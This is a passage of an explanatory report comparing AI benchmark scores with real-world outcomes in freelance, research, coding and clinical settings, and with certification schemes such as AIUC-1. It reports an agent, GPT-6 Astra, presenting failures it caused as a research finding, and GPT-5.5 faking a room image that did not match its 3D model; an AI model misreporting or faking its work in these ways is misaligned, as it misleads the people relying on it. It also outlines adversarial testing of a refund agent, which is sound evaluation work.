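The outside measure can be faulty too. Random errors in either measure reduce the correlation, roughly multiplying it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and the auditors' verdicts have a reliability of 0.5, a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of about 0.67. Errors that the two measures share raise the correlation instead. If neither the benchmark nor the auditors check whether passengers consented to a change, both will make the same mistakes and so agree.

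### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

METR (2026) compared SWE-bench Verified's automated grades with the decisions of human reviewers. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 code changes that AI agents had written for 95 issues. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they normally would, and either accepted each one or asked for revisions. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

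The agents passed the tests on a little over half of the issues, but the maintainers would have accepted their code for just over a fifth, a gap of 35 percentage points. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code ranged from poor style to fixes that didn't work or broke other code.

Maintainers aren't fully consistent either. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rate by 0.68, which narrows the gap to 24 points. With only 47 human-written changes, the true rate for such changes could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. Dividing by those values instead gives gaps of roughly 16 and 30 points, so a gap remains at either value, but its size is uncertain.

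Other features of the study affect the result in different directions. The maintainers may have recognized some of the human changes, which would raise the 68% and exaggerate the adjusted gap. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the automated tests, although such tests can be too strict, as OpenAI found. When maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes for 27 issues, they found the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one issue.

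METR had done one earlier comparison of this kind, in which its own staff reviewed one model's code on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks averaged over 500 changed lines. In the newer study, the human solutions averaged about 17, so its result is about small fixes.

The study shows that the test score overstates how often a maintainer would accept an agent's first attempt at such fixes. Agents may still be able to write acceptable code, since they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human contributors usually do, and METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The study can't establish whether the gap is growing. It appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year across the five models, but when METR counted only the models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

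### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index*, a test closer to paid work. They bought most of the projects from freelancers as samples of past work. The projects include architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

The agent receives the written brief and the input files. Three judges then independently compare its work with the professional's and determine, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics first, but found that work could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

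The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they can identify the few successes. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²), because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers partly compensated by auditing all the work that judges had marked as successful.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed about six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. The worst of the six agents completed about two. To distinguish agents with such similar results, judges also compared pairs of AI submissions for the same project.

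The rate then rose quickly, reaching 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Better models explain only part of the rise to 15.8%, because the testers also improved the agents' setup. They gave each agent a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. These choices make sense for estimating what well-equipped agents can do, but a buyer with a simpler setup would probably get lower rates.

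The index supports the claim that agents can complete a growing share of self-contained digital projects to a client's standard. It is still a benchmark, because the judges only imagine the client. It also excludes teamwork and any project that requires talking to the client, so it provides almost no evidence about the refund agent. A buyer also can't predict which projects an agent will complete from how long they take people. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't fall as projects got longer, partly because agents fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

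### The right order at the wrong level

Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and compared its verdicts with those of human judges. It adjusted the AI judge to agree with the human judges on four earlier models, whose combined automation rate was 3.3%, and then tried it on two new models.

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
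| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the old and new models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it overstated the new models' success by a factor of two to three. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a room, and the picture didn't match its 3D model. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are still bad at operating 3D software.

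The same thing could happen to an airline that tries to correct its benchmark scores. Suppose it has tested three versions of the refund agent and audited their real conversations. (All figures are invented.) For each version, the share of real conversations handled correctly was 80% of the test score, so the airline uses that ratio to predict how version 4 will do at work.

| Version | Test score | Predicted at work | Correct at work |
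|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | – | 48% |
| 2 | 70% | – | 56% |
| 3 | 80% | – | 64% |
| 4 | 95% | 76% | 70% |

Version 4 is the best agent on both measures. Its predicted result meets the insurer's 75% requirement, but its actual result doesn't. It improved mainly with polite simulated customers who give all their details at once, which real passengers rarely do. The 80% ratio was correct for the first three versions, but the airline had no evidence that it would hold for a new version that scored outside the observed range.

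### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An organization can also use its own work as the outside measure. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks and six models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). For each task, Epoch graded the output against a list of the requirements it would apply to an employee.

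The highest-scoring agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work, and the requirements the agents missed may be the hardest ones, so the score doesn't mean they did 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

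The two leaders were also close on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. So in October the index predicted the outcome at work well.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the full employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two nearly tied on the index. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center.

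The 17 points are a rough estimate because there are so few tasks. In a round of 11, a single task can change a model's average by up to nine points. The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends partly on which tasks Epoch keeps. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but it means the result doesn't measure how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

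The November result shows that two models with almost the same index score can perform very differently at one employer. Another employer might see the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, despite its weak results in software engineering.

### Finished tasks and delivered value

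The tests described so far judge one piece of work at a time, but an employer pays for the combined result. In early 2025, METR published results showing that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models of the time could complete 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Part of the explanation may be that maintainers would have rejected much of the code that passed the benchmark's tests. A good benchmark score therefore didn't guarantee faster work, though models have improved a lot since then and the slowdown may no longer occur.

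Counting finished tasks can also mislead an employer. In an invented example, a software firm tells its developers to use AI to make twice as many code changes, and they go from 1,000 a month to 2,000. The share of changes the firm later reverses stays at 3%, but the number of reversals doubles from 30 to 60. The steady share doesn't show that quality held up, because developers can raise the count of changes by splitting one into two.

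If the firm's software releases rise only from 10 a month to 13, each release involves about 154 changes instead of 100. People still have to review and test the code and decide what is worth releasing, and some of the extra code may be less valuable.

Releases, downloads and sales are closer to what matters to a business, but they depend on many things besides the agent. Downloads may stay flat because users have no time for more apps, however good the code is. Slow growth in downloads is therefore poor evidence that an agent codes badly. It is better evidence that a company's sales may not grow in proportion to the number of tasks its agent finishes. Similarly, the refund agent could close twice as many conversations without saving the airline money if the passengers it handled badly then phoned the call center.

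### The case for relying on benchmark scores

People who use benchmark scores to predict results at work have a reasonable case. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a single index can summarize their scores. If a general ability underlies most scores, it should also help with work that no benchmark covers.

Benchmark scores may also rise together because the benchmarks test similar things. The two skills that dominate the agent benchmarks surveyed by Wang and colleagues together account for less than 5% of US employment. Models also have distinct strengths. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. Epoch AI (2025) nicknamed one factor behind benchmark scores "Claudiness".

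Benchmark rankings often carry over to work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index. It also did best on the Remote Labor Index and beat its closest rival on Epoch's own tasks. Newer models generally beat older ones on both kinds of test. But much of this agreement comes from comparing different generations of models. Rankings among the current leaders are less dependable, as the conflicting results for GPT-6.2 Astra show.

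The strongest evidence for this side is how quickly results on realistic work have improved. Agents' rate on freelance projects was 2.5% in October 2025, and the best rate was more than 16 times as high 13 months later. On Epoch's tasks, the best average rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November rounds, though the tasks may not have been identical. Benchmark scores had been rising throughout, so they were a better guide to how agents would improve than the low rates of 2025 were.

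A benchmark with missing tools or tight limits can also understate how well an agent would do at work, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. An employer can remove such obstacles, give feedback and let the agent try again.

These arguments justify using benchmarks to decide which agents are worth a trial, and expecting next year's agents to be better. But an insurer still can't tell from a benchmark score how often a particular agent will make a costly mistake, because the score can be too high or too low and the size of the error varies between models. Fast progress makes this harder, because by the time someone has measured how last year's agents did at work, the airline will have moved to a newer one. The insurer could use benchmark scores to choose two or three candidates for the refund job, have auditors check each one's supervised conversations with real passengers, and repeat the audit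 whenever the airline changes the model.

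## Comparing medical scores with results in patients and clinics

An auditor can work out what the airline owed by rereading a refund conversation, but the triage assistant's advice is harder to check because the right answer may only emerge days later in a hospital. Medical researchers therefore test systems in stages that get closer to patients. McKinney and colleagues describe frameworks that start with past data, move on to silent use alongside clinicians and end with randomized trials. Exam questions and simulated cases can be added before these stages, and supervised use just before the trials, for a total of six.

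| Kind of test | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A cheap check of medical knowledge | Whether the system can use that knowledge on an untidy case |
| Simulated cases | Whether it asks for the facts it needs | Whether real patients answer like simulated ones |
| Past records | Real illnesses, often with known outcomes | How it copes with information as it arrives |
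| Silent running | Current patients, in the order they come | Whether anyone would act on its output |
| Supervised use | How clinicians or patients respond to it | What would have happened without it |
| Randomized trial | A fair comparison with care that doesn't use it | Rare harms, other settings and later versions |

In silent running, the system works on live cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output. For example, the triage assistant could read messages sent to a nurse helpline while researchers compare its advice with the nurses' advice and later hospital records. McKinney and colleagues recommend using consecutive cases in these studies, so that the sample includes unclear presentations as well as textbook ones.

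Supervised use is a separate step because people don't always benefit from good advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and in both cases did worse than the AI alone.

The earlier steps are still necessary when the later ones are done, because trials include few cases of rare conditions. A trial with 5,000 users of the triage assistant would include about 250 emergencies and perhaps one or two cases of bleeding around the brain, while past records can supply hundreds of cases of such bleeding.

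### Exam scores and hospital notes

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores on the exam benchmark MedQA predict performance on real hospital records. They classified each correct exam answer as a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they then searched the records of a large academic medical center for ten progress notes in which a physician had written the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". If the scores are predictive, a model that answers an exam question correctly should also do well on the ten matching notes.

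The first three columns of figures below come from the paper. The last column can be calculated from them because every question has the same number of matched cases.

| Model | MedQA | All real cases | Real cases matched to questions it got right | Real cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
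| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Every model did worse on the real cases, and the models' ranking changed. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two scores modest, but in the table it is about −0.06, which is practically zero. With only seven models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes, so its score may reflect its willingness to answer more than its knowledge. Without GPT-4, the correlation is 0.18.

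Alaa and colleagues also argue that a model that answers an exam question correctly is hardly more likely to be right about matching patients, because the third column is only a little higher than the second. But the second column includes the cases in the third, which shrinks the gap between them. When the third column is compared with the fourth instead, five of the seven models were at least 17 points more accurate on cases matched to questions they had answered correctly. An exam question therefore seems to give some information about whether a model can handle a given condition, even though the total score failed to rank the models. Part of this difference may arise because some conditions are easy both on the exam and in patients.

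The matching between exam questions and patient notes is rough. A note may list a diabetes drug because the patient has taken it for years, so the note doesn't test the knowledge the exam question does. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that a shared answer may not be the best sign of a similar case. They also found that MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis compared with treatment, and that real notes mention far more medical concepts per patient than exam questions do.

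They propose that hospitals run such checks on their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. The triage assistant's maker could then choose a benchmark already validated by hospitals with similar patients.

### The case for exams and other benchmarks

Qiao Jin, a medical AI researcher, defends exam questions in a personal blog post as a quick, cheap screen. In Jin's view, a high MedQA score doesn't show that a model is useful in a clinic, but a model that can't reach 60% shouldn't go on to clinical evaluation, just as a student who fails the licensing exam isn't allowed to treat patients.

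A screen is only useful if it rejects weak models without losing good ones. Among the seven models above, a 60% cut-off would have rejected Llama 3, which did best on the real cases, and kept GPT-4, which did second worst. This was one small study with rough matching, so it doesn't refute the general idea of screening. The bigger problem is that leading models now get nearly perfect scores on licensing exams, so the screen rejects almost none of them. Jin accepts that developers will need harder questions once models have mastered the existing ones.

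Benchmarks built from clinical cases may do better. *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' scores on one such benchmark, DiagnosisArena, with physicians' opinions of those models. The models questioned a simulated patient in each of nine cases, then gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Thirty-seven physicians ranked these analyses alongside ones from other physicians and rated them on seven qualities. The researchers combined the ratings into a score for perceived capability.

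Physicians generally gave higher scores to models with higher benchmark scores. A flexible curve relating the two scores across six points had an *R*² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit, but such a curve can pass close to almost any six points. The data didn't support the straight-line relationship the researchers had predicted.

The physicians could also see the reference answers while rating, so their ratings and the benchmark both partly measured agreement with an answer key. But the physicians' rankings depended most on whether they found an analysis clinically acceptable, which the benchmark largely ignores because it focuses on the top diagnosis. One physician criticized a model for recommending a large infusion of fluid to a patient with kidney injury and heart failure, who couldn't have tolerated it. The study gives some support for using such a benchmark to choose models for further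 testing, but it has no data on what happened to patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

Tests on real patient records can also mislead if the records come from hospitals other than the one using the model. Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, sold hospitals a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It is an older kind of prediction model, not a language model.

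Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

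At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. A hospital that relied on the vendor's AUC wouldn't have known about the false alarms or the missed cases.

Patients, record-keeping and definitions of sepsis differ between hospitals. McKinney and colleagues also warn about information from later in a patient's care. For example, if the test records include antibiotics that staff gave because they already suspected sepsis, a model can score well by detecting that suspicion, which gives staff no useful warning. A certifier should therefore ask for results from hospitals that weren't involved in developing the model, using only the data available at the time of each prediction.

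### Members of the public using chatbots

Hospital records can't show what happens when untrained people describe their own symptoms. The randomized trial by Bean and colleagues, discussed earlier, tested this with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for the control group, who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

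| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group was significantly more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition (1.76 times the odds), and the two groups were about equally good at choosing the level of care.

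Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with over 90% of cases when they had the full scenario, partly because people left out symptoms. People then often failed to pick out the right suggestion from an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct. This second failure accounts for more than half of the total loss, and a benchmark that grades only the model's replies would miss it.

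In one pair of conversations, two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

For the triage assistant, the table's second column, level of care, matters more than the first. The models alone almost always named a relevant condition but chose the right level of care only 56% of the time. A test of diagnosis doesn't measure how well a model judges urgency, which is evidently a different skill.

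Neither MedQA questions nor simulated users predicted real users' results well. Bean and colleagues collected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. With simulated users, the level of care was either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. When a model's simulated users scored 10 points higher on a scenario, its real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher, and the two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

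The participants weren't ill or frightened. The data come from August to October 2024, so the percentages don't describe current models. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice. Their makers could test this by repeating the trial, which paid each participant £2.25.

### Triage by consumer health products

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the product on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In 52% of the emergencies, the product recommended less urgent care than patients needed. It recognized classic emergencies such as stroke, but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) or impending respiratory failure to be evaluated within 24 to 48 hours. When relatives in the story played down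 the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases often changed, usually to something less urgent.

The 960 replies cover only 60 cases, but no plausible correction for sample size would make 52% consistent with the 2% limit in the triage assistant's claim.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) raises a different objection, that the test's rigid format caused some of the failures. On one asthma case, three models recommended the right level of care 0% to 24% of the time when limited to fixed options, but 100% of the time when answering in their own words. The researchers then gave the original 60 cases to six leading models in four formats.

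| How the patient's message was written | How the model answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original structured prompt | Fixed options | 81.8% |
| Original structured prompt | Free text | 80.6% |
| Natural message | Fixed options | 84.4% |
| Natural message | Free text | 78.7% |

The format changed overall scores by less than six points, with free text slightly below fixed options, so the asthma case seems to be an exception. The scores of around 80% are also consistent with the finding about ChatGPT Health, because they come from other systems and cover all levels of urgency. If a quarter of the cases were emergencies, a system could under-triage 52% of them and still score 87% overall by getting everything else right.

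Results from other triage tools look better. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools. However, the studies defined under-triage differently, and the one with the lowest rate counted only cases with a risk of harm. In the study with the highest rate, researchers reviewed each of 21 critical assessments and found no danger to patients, but with so few cases, the true rate of danger could still be as high as 13%.

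The review also includes a study in which 53% of the people whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours. Some emergencies could therefore go untreated even if a triage assistant gave perfect advice.

### Three studies at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, provides an unusual chance to follow one tool through several stages. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check what the officers write in patients' records.

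The first version gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found that the advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them. They also judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, and 67 of those recommendations appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. In 118 visits, the tool reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes. Follow-up found no patient injured by the harmful advice. A certifier who measured only agreement with guidelines would have missed the potentially harmful recommendations, the reduced risks and the follow-up result.

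The second version runs in the background and interrupts the clinician only for serious concerns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The difference in diagnostic errors was about one per 18 visits. When an AI model rated the records, the reductions appeared larger, at 19% and 22%.

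The physicians reviewed only records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could reduce apparent errors more than it improves care. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers work for Penda, OpenAI or the county government, so the tool's operator and the model's developer both had a stake in the result.

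*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, expert-judged treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

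The two groups of clinicians weren't spread evenly across the clinics, and one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the result depends on the adjustment, and neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted result establishes an effect. The researchers also lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These patients are a small share of the total, but the difference of 32 between the groups is larger than the difference of eight treatment failures.

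Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan in the AI group's notes. The headline of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this improvement but omits that the main outcome showed no significant difference.

One possible reason better notes didn't lead to measurably better health is that clinicians often didn't fully follow the tool's advice. Experts rated the advice as safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 serious alerts, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% and partly in another 57.3%. Another possible reason is that most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so few errors have visible consequences within two weeks.

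Suppose the tool prevents a diagnostic error in 5.5% of visits, as in the earlier study, and one in 20 such errors leads to a treatment failure (an invented figure). The tool would then prevent fewer than three failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need roughly 75,000 patients, nearly eight times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician credited the tool with prompting her to refer a child, whose condition a specialist then confirmed. The tool may help in such cases even if they are too rare to change the average.

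Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that finding no difference between the groups doesn't prove equal safety, although the trial's summary calls the tool safe. Reviewers found no serious event that the tool had caused. But only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalized, so the odds could have been anywhere from 70% lower to 94% higher with the tool. The evidence on treatment failure is stronger, because the estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A regulator who had set a margin of five extra failures per 1,000 in advance could have accepted that as non-inferior care.

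The result applies to clinical officers who made every decision themselves while a tool checked their notes. It does not support using a triage assistant that advises the public without a clinician, even if both tools use the same model.

### KnowBench and the unedited note

Trials are expensive, but a company whose product is already in use can collect data at almost no cost on how clinicians respond to it. *KnowBench* (Kang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a benchmark based on such data. Kang and Zhang work for Knowtex, whose software drafts visit notes for clinicians to correct and sign. Their measure, Effort Reduction, is the share of the draft that remains in the signed note. It was 97.99% over more than a million signed visits.

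The data have real strengths. The patients are real, nobody could have leaked the questions, and each clinician signs the note into a legal record. But the measure counts words, not the importance of the words. Suppose the software writes a 500-word draft. (All cases are invented.)

| What the draft is like | What the clinician does | Effort Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Signs it | 100% |
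| Gives the wrong dose of a drug | Doesn't notice, and signs it | 100% |
| Leaves out the patient's chest pain | Adds 40 words about it | 100% |
| Says "no penicillin allergy" about an allergic patient | Deletes "no" | 99.8% |
| Correct but wordy | Cuts 100 words | 80% |

The safest draft that the clinician edits gets the lowest score. Additions don't lower the score, so the measure can't detect omissions, which made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark. An average of 97.99% corresponds to about ten changed words in a 500-word note, and those words could be trivial or the most important ones.

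Kang and Zhang concede much of this, writing that "acceptance is not correctness". Their own protocol requires figures on how much of the final note the software wrote and how many drafts clinicians signed, but they withhold both. Without these figures, as they acknowledge, a reader can't tell whether clinicians kept clinical content or standard text that they never meant to edit. The software also draws on the patient's previous notes, so some of what clinicians keep is old material that they may not have reread. Knowtex audits a sample of signed notes for accuracy but does not publish the results.

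In the records review at Penda, more than half of the harmful recommendations made it at least partly into the final notes, which is a reason to doubt that clinicians catch most errors. Clinicians may read a drafted note more carefully than advice because they have to sign it, but that would need to be checked.

An independent team could test whether unedited notes are correct by recording some visits, with the patients' consent, and comparing each signed note with the recording. If the team found serious errors in 15 of 500 unedited notes, the error rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8% to 4.9%. At that rate, about 15,000 of half a million unedited notes would contain a serious error, and KnowBench would score each of them 100%.

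## What certification schemes and regulators accept as evidence, and for how long

Certifiers may ask for little of the evidence described so far. AIUC-1, the best-known scheme for AI agents, mostly examines a company's safeguards. Regulators of medical software review what each maker submits about its own product. Neither requires a particular benchmark score. Three proposals for clinical AI would rely more on measured performance, and two of them include a test score.

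| Scheme | What it approves | Who tests | Main evidence | Numerical pass mark | When approval lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 (private) | A named agent product | The scheme's owner, while outside auditors check controls | Policies, settings, logs, attack tests | None in the requirements | After 12 months, or if quarterly tests stop |
| FDA device authorization (US) | A device for a stated use | The maker, with FDA review | Performance data, sometimes clinical studies | Varies by product | No fixed date |
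| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system for a stated purpose | The maker or an approved outside body | Technical file, declared accuracy | None | At most four or five years, if an outside body issued a certificate |
| Exam-based license (proposed) | A system for a defined role in one setting | Examiners, then supervising clinicians | Exam scores and reviewed cases | The human median on each exam | One or two years |
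| Provisional license (proposed) | A company's clinical AI service | The company, under state supervision | Results with real patients | "Human benchmarks", undefined | State rules would decide |
| Minimum standard for models (proposed) | The model inside a product | A body that holds secret questions | Answers about local rules | Yes, not yet settled | When the rules or the model change |

### AIUC-1

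The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) owns AIUC-1. The full AIUC-1 requirements accompany AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. The July release of AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and wider harm to society. Many concern paperwork and controls, such as a plan for who contacts customers after a harmful mistake. Six call for tests at least every three months, on deliberate attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's role, invented facts, misuse of tools and any further risks the company has listed.

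AIUC illustrates the process with an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. The company first shows the settings that restrict which payment tools the agent can use and how much it can pay, along with records of past tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent take forbidden actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its role. The report lists the acceptance criteria, findings, fixes and remaining risk. The institution using the agent decides whether that risk is acceptable.

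For the invented refund agent, this process could expose a serious weakness, such as paying anyone who claims to be a supervisor. According to Sensiba, an audit firm, an agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. As with other tests built from attacks, the results can't be converted into an error rate for ordinary passengers, so the insurer still wouldn't know how much money the agent loses per 1,000 ordinary conversations. The named tests also check for forbidden payments, but they check for wrongly withheld refunds only if the company lists that as a risk.

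The requirements set no maximum error rate. The closest thing to a limit is a 10% rise or fall in performance on evaluations, which they give as an example of a change that should need internal approval. If a refund agent's accuracy fell from 98% to 90%, it would make five times as many errors, but the drop would still be under 10%.

AIUC revises its AIUC-1 standard every quarter. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that the January 2026 revision clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents. Frequent revision lets AIUC respond to new kinds of attack, but two certificates from the same year may be based on different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which version applied.

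### Who chooses the scope and the auditor

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser objects that the vendor decides which agent to certify and which tools and data the audit covers. The vendor also chooses the auditor. Since auditors compete for repeat business, a strict one may lose clients to a lenient one.

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, answer to separate accreditation bodies, and ISO (2025) has published requirements for their audits. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI audits operational controls for AIUC-1, and three outside bodies have accredited it to certify under ISO/IEC 42001.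 But ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, so it can't replace a test of what an agent does.

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the certification process from the point of view of Schellman, the first accredited auditor. AIUC looks for gaps in a company's safeguards, helps to close them and then runs the technical tests, after which the auditor makes the final assessment. This probably makes agents safer, because companies repair faults before certification, but it also means that AIUC tests a system it has helped to prepare. An insurer should ask whether the final tests used new attacks or repeated those the company had just learned to block.

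Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. The strength of that reason depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays. Suppose certifying a weak agent brings in $50,000 and adds $200,000 to expected claims (both figures are invented). A certifier that pays claims in full loses $150,000 by being lenient, while one that pays a tenth of each claim gains $30,000.

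AIUC discloses its commercial interest and writes that certificates should "inform, and never substitute for" an institution's own judgment. It also warns that if many institutions rely on a few testers or methods, they may all miss the same fault.

### Medical devices and decision support in the United States

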